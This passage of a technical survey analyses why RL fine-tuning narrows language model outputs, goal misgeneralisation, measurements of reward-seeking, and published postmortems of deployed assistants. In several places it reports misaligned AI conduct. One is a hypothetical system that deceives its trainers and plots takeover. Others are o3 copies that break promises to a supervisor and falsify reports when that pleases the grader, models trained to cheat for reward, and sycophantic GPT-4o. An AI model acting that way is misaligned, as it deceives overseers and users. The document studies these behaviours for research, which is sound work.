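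The concentrated distribution is right 5 percentage points more often than the spread-out one, but it is 1.22 nats from the base model instead of 0.44. The two have the same J when 0.05 = β·0.78, which gives β = 0.064. Below that value, the concentrated distribution has the higher J because its small advantage in accuracy outweighs its large loss of variety. Matching the filtered model would require moving 7% of the probability in the spread-out distribution, compared with 54% in the concentrated one.

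This example ranks fixed distributions and involves no training. For a test with training, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are correct. He limited the model so that its third token could depend only on the second, not the first. The model therefore can't represent the filtered model. With only 27 sequences, he could calculate every gradient exactly, without sampling.

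At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Eight base models showed the same general pattern. The same limited network can come much closer to the filtered model, but the version with the smallest KL(filtered model‖model) is right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model.

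However, the network's limits don't fully explain why training collapsed to one sequence. The network can represent any mixture of 000, 111 and 222, and every such mixture is always correct. If a mixture keeps the base model's proportions, its KL penalty is −log of the total probability of its sequences under the base model. That total is larger for all three sequences than for any one of them, so the mixture of all three has a smaller penalty and a higher J than the single sequence training ended at.

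Dymetman reports further evidence of an optimisation problem. When he removed the limit, so that the network could represent the filtered model, training from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

### Why common answers crowd out rare ones

d'Aliberti and colleagues explain how training can narrow a model's answers when the reward treats all correct answers alike. A solution that the model already prefers appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still.

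For example, suppose a model has a separate parameter for each response and gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Both correct answers earn the same reward, so without a KL penalty the gradient for each one's parameter is proportional to the answer's probability. The gradient starts at 0.18 for the common answer and 0.06 for the rare one, so the common answer's parameter initially rises three times as fast. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the common answer goes from 3 times as likely as the rare one to 8 times as likely when the model is right 90% of the time, and 24 times as likely when it is right 99% of the time.

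With any KL penalty, the target for this reward would keep the ratio at 3:1. Given enough time, the penalty would return the model to that ratio, but its strength is proportional to β. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe the same imbalance for the distance to the target, KL(model‖target). Its gradient includes the reward multiplied by 1/β, so when β is small, the reward for correct answers far outweighs the term that preserves the base model's proportions. Sampling makes recovery harder, because a rare solution may disappear from the training batches.

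*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, and says that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. d'Aliberti and colleagues blame the dynamics of training, and say that right-or-wrong rewards don't themselves favour concentration. These positions are closer than they sound, because following the objective's gradient favours some correct answers over others even though the objective scores any mix of correct answers equally.

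When d'Aliberti and colleagues added a KL penalty and raised its weight, β, the model kept more variety but solved fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. For these rewards, β doesn't affect the target's proportions among correct answers. The extra variety therefore suggests that a stronger penalty kept training closer to those proportions.

They also tried storing one example of each correct solution found during training and practising the stored solutions equally. On the smallest model, their best version raised success within eight attempts by 90% compared with a variant of GRPO, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. This supports their explanation, since a stored solution no longer has to reappear by chance. But practising stored solutions also adds a term to the objective, so the comparison doesn't hold the target fixed.

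### Experiments that change the divergence

Many researchers blame the loss of variety on reverse KL, KL(model‖target), because it penalises a model only lightly for missing part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, once training has finished, this matters only if the model can't represent the target.

Kruszewski and colleagues ran the cleaner test of the divergence by keeping the target fixed. Their target was the filtered model, and they trained toward it with a family of divergences controlled by a number α. At α = 0 the divergence is forward KL, KL(target‖model), and as α approaches 1 it approaches reverse KL. During training, a sampled response gets a reward based on

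(target probability/model probability)^(1−α).

In Dymetman's example, the concentrated distribution gives B a probability of 0.05 and C a probability of 0.88, while the filtered model gives them 0.44 and 0.36. With α = 0, the formula gives 8.8 for B and 0.41 for C, so training strongly favours B, the neglected answer. This preference weakens as α rises. The values are 2.97 and 0.64 at α = 0.5, and 1.02 and 0.99 at α = 0.99, where training hardly distinguishes between the two correct answers.

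The researchers trained models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Of all the methods they tested, low values of α gave the highest share of theorems proved at least once in 256 attempts. High values gave the best success rate on a single attempt. If every version had reached the filtered model, all would have performed the same, so at least some must have missed it. The choice of divergence affected which part of the target they missed.

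Li and colleagues instead tested a change to the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The table gives results, in percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of database problems, Bird and Spider. The model was trained only on Bird. "One answer" is the accuracy of the model's most likely answer.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts |
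|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

On Bird, both penalties preserved more of the model's success over 16 attempts than GRPO did, with almost equal results. The forward KL method had a clear advantage only on the unfamiliar Spider problems, and even there it fell well short of the original model. These results give little support to the claim that reverse KL is the main cause of the collapse.

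They also don't isolate the effect of the divergence. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the target, although with right-or-wrong rewards both targets keep the base model's proportions among correct answers. The forward KL method also applies only the penalty on questions the model already answers well, and only the reward on harder ones. Its advantage on Spider may come from this split.

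*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two explanations. It attributes the narrow results of GRPO to reverse KL, but in its derivation the target shrinks to the single highest-scoring response, so no other divergence could restore variety. Its remedy adds a term that trains the model to match a distribution over each batch of samples in which every response keeps some probability. On a set of hard optimisation problems, this raised the average quality of solutions from 40.1% to 43.9%. Since the new term adds variety to the training target, the improvement doesn't show that reverse KL alone caused the narrow results.

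### Raters who prefer familiar text

All these explanations take the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety back to the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will favour conventional responses. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

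r(y) = true quality + a·log π0(y),

where a measures the preference for text that the base model finds likely. (They call it α.) Putting this into the target formula gives a target proportional to

π0(y)^(1 + a/β)·exp(true quality/β).

Among equally good responses, the target raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one, which shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. A smaller β strengthens the effect.

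The researchers estimated a using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people rated as more helpful the response to which a large language model assigned a higher probability. The estimate was 0.57 with one model's probabilities and 0.65 with another's, each with a margin of 0.07.

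The effect is real in this dataset, but its cause is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more probable. If so, raters would be rewarding good writing, and the estimate would overstate their preference for familiar text.

The size of the effect on the target is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the target formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Suppose two responses are each 100 tokens long, and one is more likely by 0.4 nats per token, or 40 nats in total. With a = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a bias that depends on the per-token figure multiplies the ratio of their probabilities in the target by e^2.28, or about 10. If the bias depends on the total, the factor is e^228. The measurement supports the first factor much better than the second.

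Preference ratings also can't explain variety that disappears before they are used in training. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems, and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% before further training, 20.8% after training on example responses and 10.8% after DPO on preferences. Training on examples accounts for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost, although each stage removed about half of the variety that remained. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can raise or lower variety toward the level in the training data, depending on the model and the data.

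Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the lost variety without further training. They asked the model for several responses along with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling, and the poem score after DPO rose to about 30%. The trained model could still produce varied poems, though it rarely did when asked for one at a time. This doesn't confirm that raters caused the loss, because a new prompt has its own target. The request for probabilities may not matter much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

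### How far the accounts conflict

Most of the accounts can be true together, because they concern different rewards and different kinds of variety.

| Account | Reward | Variety in the target | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Graded scores, small β | Little | The target |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Right or wrong | The base model's proportions, which they consider too uneven | The target |
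| Dymetman | Right or wrong, small β | The base model's proportions | A limited model trained with reverse KL |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | Right or wrong | The base model's proportions | Reverse KL |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Right or wrong | No correct answer favoured by the reward | Feedback between sampling and training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human ratings | Less than in the base model | The raters |

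For right-or-wrong rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same target as Dymetman but judge it by a different standard. The target is inadequate if the goal is to produce each correct answer equally often, but sound if the goal is to keep what the base model could do, in which case any further concentration is a training failure. Keeping what the base model could do seems the better standard for diagnosing training, since even a model that training had left unchanged would fail the equal-frequency standard.

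Researchers disagree about reverse KL's role in the loss of variety. Dymetman's unrestricted network collapsed even though it could represent the target. When a network can represent the target, the direction of the divergence doesn't change the optimum. The Lean experiment suggests that it can still change the path training takes, so a different divergence may help even where reverse KL has the right optimum.

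When chat assistants are trained on human preferences, graded scores make a narrow target more likely, and a preference for familiar text would narrow it further. Developers of these assistants should examine the reward and β before changing the divergence.

### An experiment that could separate them

You can't tell from a trained model's answers alone whether variety was lost in the target or in training. In the example where training turned a ratio of 3:1 into 24:1, the target was still 3:1. But if a reward model had scored the common answer 0.208 points higher than the rare one, then with β = 0.1 the target ratio would have been 3·e^2.08, or about 24:1, and a model with a 24:1 ratio would have matched its target. The trained model's V is 0.077 in both cases, but the target's V is 0.375 in the first and 0.077 in the second.

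To tell these cases apart, researchers need a problem with few enough possible answers to calculate the target exactly. They could then proceed as follows:

1. Compute the base model's probability for every possible answer, and score every answer with both a right-or-wrong checker and a reward model trained on human ratings.
2. Calculate the exact target for each reward at several values of β, and measure V in the base model and in each target.
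3. Train the model in the usual way with each reward and β, repeat each run several times, and measure V again.
4. Train another copy by summing over all the answers instead of sampling, from several starting points, and keep the version with the highest J.

A drop in V between the base model and the target comes from the reward and β. A drop between the target and the best version from step 4 suggests that the model can't represent the target. A further drop in the ordinary runs comes from sampling or from the path of training. To estimate how much of the loss comes from the raters, researchers could subtract the measured preference for familiar text from the reward model's scores and recalculate the target.

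GX-Chen and colleagues' task with the answers 1 and 2 is already small enough for most of this. The base model's probabilities for 1 and 2 determine their ratio in the target. Comparing that ratio with the one in each finished run would show how much of the collapse the target required.

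## Failures on inputs that training never covered

The tests so far compare a model with its target on prompts where developers know the reward. Users also send prompts unlike any in training, and a model can misbehave on those even if it matched its target on every training prompt. Korbak's distinction between a wrong target and bad approximation is harder to apply to these prompts, because the target for them may be unclear.

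### Several targets fit the same training

The training objective J is an average over the training prompts, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds to a prompt that never appears in training. The model responds to such a prompt using the same parameters it uses for every other prompt, so its response depends on what it happened to learn from the training prompts.

If the reward comes from a program or a reward model, developers can use it to score responses to the new prompt, and the usual formula gives a target for that prompt. But any other reward that gives the same scores throughout training would have produced the same model, and it may define a very different target for the new prompt. Reward models can also misjudge strange responses to familiar prompts, but here the prompt is unfamiliar.

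The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. In 2021, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on program-generated levels of the game, rewarding them only for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. In this kind of failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

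The original training settled little about what the agent should do on new levels, because a reward for fetching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are identical on every training level. Suppose that on a new level the agent can either fetch the coin or run to the end, that the base model does each half the time, and that β = 0.5. If the coin earns one point, the target fetches it 88% of the time. If reaching the end earns the point, the target runs to the end 88% of the time. An agent that runs to the end on 88% of new levels therefore matches the target exactly under the end reward, but is 1.52 nats from the target under the coin reward.

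Brown and Young (2026) have since studied this kind of generalisation on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and compared over 100 of these sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Their results suggest that salient features help drive the agents' behaviour in those environments.

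### Two versions of the same failure

In CoinRun, the researchers wrote the reward as a program, so they know that the agents failed to pursue it. But when the reward comes from human judgement, there may be no agreed way to extend it to new situations.

AI safety researchers usually discuss this problem in terms of outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means that the reward fails to capture what people want, and inner misalignment means that the trained model fails to pursue what the reward was meant to teach. In 2023 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that attempts to sort failures into these two categories are often confused. (He is not the Shah whose team studied KL estimators.)

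His example is an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Programmers check them and merge the useful ones, and the system earns a reward for every merge. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After release, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

In a longer version of the story, the explanation is that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, while it was already planning to take over the world.

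Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. Most called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the longer one inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the longer version only adds information to the short one. If the longer one is clearly inner misalignment, the short one must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

One reader defended the majority's answers by saying that the short version is ambiguous but much more likely to be outer misalignment. That reasoning would make the answers consistent, but Shah doubted that more than one person in the survey had used it. He suspected that people say "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the model's thinking. Most failures involve both, so people can't classify them this way.

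### Three ways to classify a failure

Shah considered three definitions that would at least give consistent answers. One compares the ideal objective (what people really want), the design objective (what the designers built into training) and the revealed objective (what the model's behaviour suggests it pursues). Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives.

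Nobody can say for certain what the design objective was, because two descriptions of it fit every reward the system received in training. If the objective was how well a pull request implements a feature, as judged by a programmer, then the human farms do badly on it and the misalignment is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer merges the pull request, then the farms do very well on it and the misalignment is outer.

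Another definition depends only on the feedback given on the training data. A failure is outer misalignment if that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly from it. This definition doesn't require imagining a programmer's verdict on a human farm, but it does require deciding what counts as bad feedback. In the longer version, the programmers rewarded useful work that the system did to deceive them. That feedback was good if feedback only has to reward the right action. But if it has to reward the right action done for the right reasons, the feedback was bad and the same failure becomes outer misalignment.

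This definition also needs a limit on how many mistakes the feedback may contain. Raters often disagree, so if a single bad rating were enough to make a failure count as outer misalignment, every failure of a real assistant would count.

The remaining definition, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, classifies a failure by its root cause. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), he proposes asking how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The misalignment is outer if correcting a few rewards would have prevented it, and inner if the model was so strongly disposed to generalise badly that almost no change to the rewards would have helped. Shah thinks this definition builds intuition better than the others, but finds it hard to make precise because a failure often has no single root cause.

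In CoinRun's original levels, the coin is at the end of the level, so no change to the rewards could have taught the agents to tell the two apart. The failure therefore counts as inner misalignment under Ngo's test, which varies the rewards while holding the inputs fixed. But moving the coin in about 2% of levels largely prevented the failure without any change to the reward, so a developer who considers the choice of levels part of specifying the task could fairly call the failure outer misalignment.

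Ngo accepts that whether a failure counts as outer can also change as technology improves. Developers currently reward a model's actions. If they learn to reward its internal activity as well, they could penalise deceptive reasoning directly, and more failures would then count as outer. He considers this an advantage because faults are easier to fix when developers can correct them through the reward.

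Experiments show that two reasonable tests of whether particular training examples caused a behaviour can disagree. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini further trained only on example responses, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. For these two behaviours, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the example responses removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts from training did not. A researcher who only replaced the responses would conclude that those examples caused the behaviour, while one who only deleted the examples would conclude that they did not. Perhaps the remaining data also taught the behaviour and the new responses counteracted it.

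### Can a reward that nobody gave explain anything?

One reader of Shah's argument replied that developers often know what reward they would have given in a new situation, because they can run the reward function or the reward model on it, or ask the raters. The same reader's more basic objection to classifying failures this way was that a reward nobody gave during training had no influence on the finished model, so it can't have caused the model's behaviour.

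A reward model's scores on prompts that training left out can't explain what past training did, but they can help predict what will happen if developers add those prompts to training. Suppose an assistant corrects users on every subject in its training data but flatters them about legal documents, which the data left out. Training on legal prompts will probably help if the reward model scores honest legal advice above flattery, and will probably make the fault worse if it scores flattery higher. Developers can test this with little compute by using best-of-n sampling on legal prompts.

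Human raters are harder to query in extreme cases. A programmer trapped in a human farm would presumably merge the useless pull request, while a free programmer who learned about the farm would refuse. Developers could call either answer "the reward the programmer would have given", so, as Shah points out, they have to choose a counterfactual before they can meaningfully classify the failure.

Another reader thought the terms still work when rewards depend only on a model's outward behaviour. On this view, the question is whether training ever rewarded something the programmers didn't want. It never did in either version of the story, so both are inner misalignment. Shah prefers to use the terms to structure a plan in which developers find a way to give good feedback, and then a way to make sure the model generalises well from it. This is probably more useful, since a plan doesn't require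 assigning each failure to one category.

### Experiments that separate models with the same training behaviour

Goal misgeneralisation in a language model might mean aiming for a high score instead of doing the task. The score comes from a grader, an automated process such as a set of tests for code. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically to one that does what the developers intend.

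In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such models apart by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on fictional memos, articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The more closely the copies' code followed the grader's supposed preference, the more "reward-seeking" the model was.

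The method was this elaborate for two reasons. A capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested and respond to the test rather than the preference. Describing only one party's preference also gave misleading results. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law prefers comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

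The researchers tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may have been too weak to reverse that.

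They then tested four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies favored the grader over users, the leadership or EU law more than earlier copies did. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties. The trend varied between tasks, though, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

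Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

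| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task as it did before reading any documents. The large difference therefore came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which made the late copy keep its word. A test of whether the model would falsify reports gave a similar pattern.

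These results are strong evidence that the late copy's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. They don't show whether o3's original target was wrong. If o3's graders gave full marks for tasks completed by breaking a promise, the target rewarded dishonesty. If no training task involved a promise, the reward didn't cover promises, and the model carried over a habit from other tasks. An investigator would need the original tasks and graders to tell which happened.

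Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for a higher score. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

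Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that other models behave as o3 did.

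The method also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might pursue a high score for its own sake or to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would fit training about equally well. Distinguishing these motives would take further experiments in which they lead to different actions.

### How training spreads a habit that nobody rewarded

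Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s(y) measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω(y) be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω(y), s(y)).

The covariance is taken over responses from the model before the update. If responses with the trait gain more probability than others, the trait spreads, even if it did nothing to earn the reward. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes with the model, such as patterns in its internal activity.)

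Shapira and colleagues' theorem about sycophancy is the same equation applied to a single jump from the base model to the target, where ω = exp(r/β)/Z. Soubki and colleagues apply the equation to each update during training, so their version holds whether or not the model is approaching its target. But it requires the probabilities from after each update, so it can account for a change in behaviour but can't forecast one.

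Researchers tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and only a correct answer earned a reward. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then asked 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much changing the hint changed the answer. The changes they calculated with the equation closely matched the measured ones.

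This design also shows where the two-way division begins to fail. When training hints are right 90% of the time, a weak model may get more reward by following them than by doing the arithmetic. If it then follows wrong hints, that is an approximation error, because it has missed its target on the other 10% of training questions. If every training hint were right, just as the coin was always at the end of the level, the training objective would reward following hints and solving problems equally. Following a wrong hint would then be a failure to generalise, even though the model had met its target on every training prompt.

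Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces another mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers verified it in experiments across reinforcement learning pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that one such pressure is training diversity, which makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out very unlikely, as long as the tasks are diverse enough.

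In a simplified example, training has 100 batches, and each batch in which a strategy helps multiplies its weight by e^0.1. A habit that helps in only one environment gains only from that environment's batches, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards gains from all 100. With two environments, each habit gains from 50 batches, and the general strategy overtakes it only if the habit's starting weight was less than about 150 times the general strategy's. With 50 environments, each habit gains from two batches, and that limit rises to about 18,000 times.

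If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to train on more varied cases. More varied levels helped in CoinRun because in some of them running to the end earned nothing. But a model that correctly works out what each new grader rewards will score well on varied cases too, so adding them won't train the habit away and may strengthen it.

### Stating the counterfactual

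When a model misbehaves on an unfamiliar prompt, the question of whether the target was wrong or training missed it has no answer until the researcher specifies which reward defines the target, on which inputs, and what else stays fixed. For the assistant that flatters users about legal documents, a complete question would be whether it would still flatter them if training had used the same base model, algorithm and β but had included 1,000 legal prompts scored by the current reward model.

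Developers can test whether a model fails on legal prompts because training never covered them by running the training again with those prompts included. To test the reward, they can do a further run in which careful lawyers, rather than the reward model, score the legal prompts. In both runs, the legal prompts should replace the same number of ordinary ones, so that the total amount of training stays the same.

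| Legal prompts with the current reward | Legal prompts with lawyers' scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery disappears | Flattery disappears | The reward was adequate, but training lacked such prompts |
| Flattery remains | Flattery disappears | The current reward is wrong, or too weak, on legal prompts |
| Flattery remains | Flattery remains | The algorithm, the base model or β is the main suspect |
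| Flattery disappears | Flattery remains | The lawyers' scores may be too noisy or too close together to learn from |

Even the first result is ambiguous, because an assistant that stops flattering users on legal prompts may have learned to be honest or may have learned that graders check legal advice. To find out which, developers would have to test it on another subject that training left out, or change what it has learned about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

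## What developers found after failures in deployed systems

When a released assistant misbehaves, its developer can restore an earlier version of one part of the system and see whether the fault disappears. If it does, something that changed between the two versions either caused the fault or exposed it. The developer can restore an earlier model to test everything that changed in training, or keep the same model and restore earlier software to test how the company runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several investigations of this kind.

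### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

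In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

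If so, the target was wrong, even though the main signal was as sound as before. In the earlier example, the sound reward gives two points for correcting a false belief. Suppose a user-feedback signal gives two points for agreeing and nothing for other responses. Averaging the two signals produces the flawed reward from that example, which raises the target's rate of agreement from 6% to 32%.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. They didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the results of the other automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If users rate flattery too highly, that error raises both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour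 "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't identify which change did, and it would have removed a fault in the training algorithm as well as a wrong target. A wrong target is still more likely, because user feedback can favour agreement and experiments have shown that changing the reward changes sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new reward. Testing three changes in every combination would take eight training runs. A first step that needs less compute would be best-of-n sampling from the model before reinforcement learning, once with the old mix of rewards and once with the new one.

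### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

OpenAI had more direct evidence about a reward when it investigated ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and later models mentioned goblins and other creatures even more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

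The investigators then compared responses the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher. This is strong evidence that the reward favoured these responses, but they may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

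The wrong reward doesn't fully explain the habit. OpenAI applied it only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Each prompt has its own target, and the Nerdy reward didn't add goblins to the targets for ordinary prompts. The extra goblins there look like an approximation error, in which a habit learned in one context spread to another.

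The error could then become part of a later training target. OpenAI uses some of its models' responses as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such examples starts reinforcement learning with a higher probability of mentioning goblins, and the KL penalty tends to preserve that higher probability.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Retiring the personality removed its prompt without retraining the model, so the drop shows how much the prompt contributed but doesn't test the reward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, removing the reward and filtering the data will together have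 worked, but nobody will know how much each contributed.

### A sampler that lost the most likely word

In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was in the step that selects the most likely tokens.

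At each step, Claude's sampler keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random, weighted by probability. Anthropic saved time on Google's TPU chips by using an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, and the most likely token could be left out.

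For example, suppose the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If the sampler drops the first token, it chooses the others 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. At that position, the sampled distribution has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the model's own, although the model hasn't changed. This approximation error arises after training, unlike the software mismatches that can disturb training itself.

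Anthropic had seen a related symptom in December 2024, when the most likely token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero, where the sampler should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround and later found that parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they deployed a fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

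Users had good reason to think the model itself had got worse. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as which operations had run before it. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, while other users got normal answers, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

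Anthropic's engineers isolated the compiler bug by writing a short program that reproduced the faulty selection without running Claude. The same program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which ruled out the model's parameters and pointed to how the compiler handled the code for TPUs. They reversed the August change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. They noticed that users' complaints about Claude Opus 3 also fitted the bug, and reversed the change for that model on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Finally, they replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

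A rollback alone could have misled the engineers. It would have restored the old workaround, which would have stopped the symptoms but left the compiler bug in place. They might then have blamed the new code, when its main fault was to expose an older problem. The short program is much stronger evidence that the bug existed, but it can't show how many of the complaints the bug explains, especially for Sonnet 4, which all three bugs may have affected.

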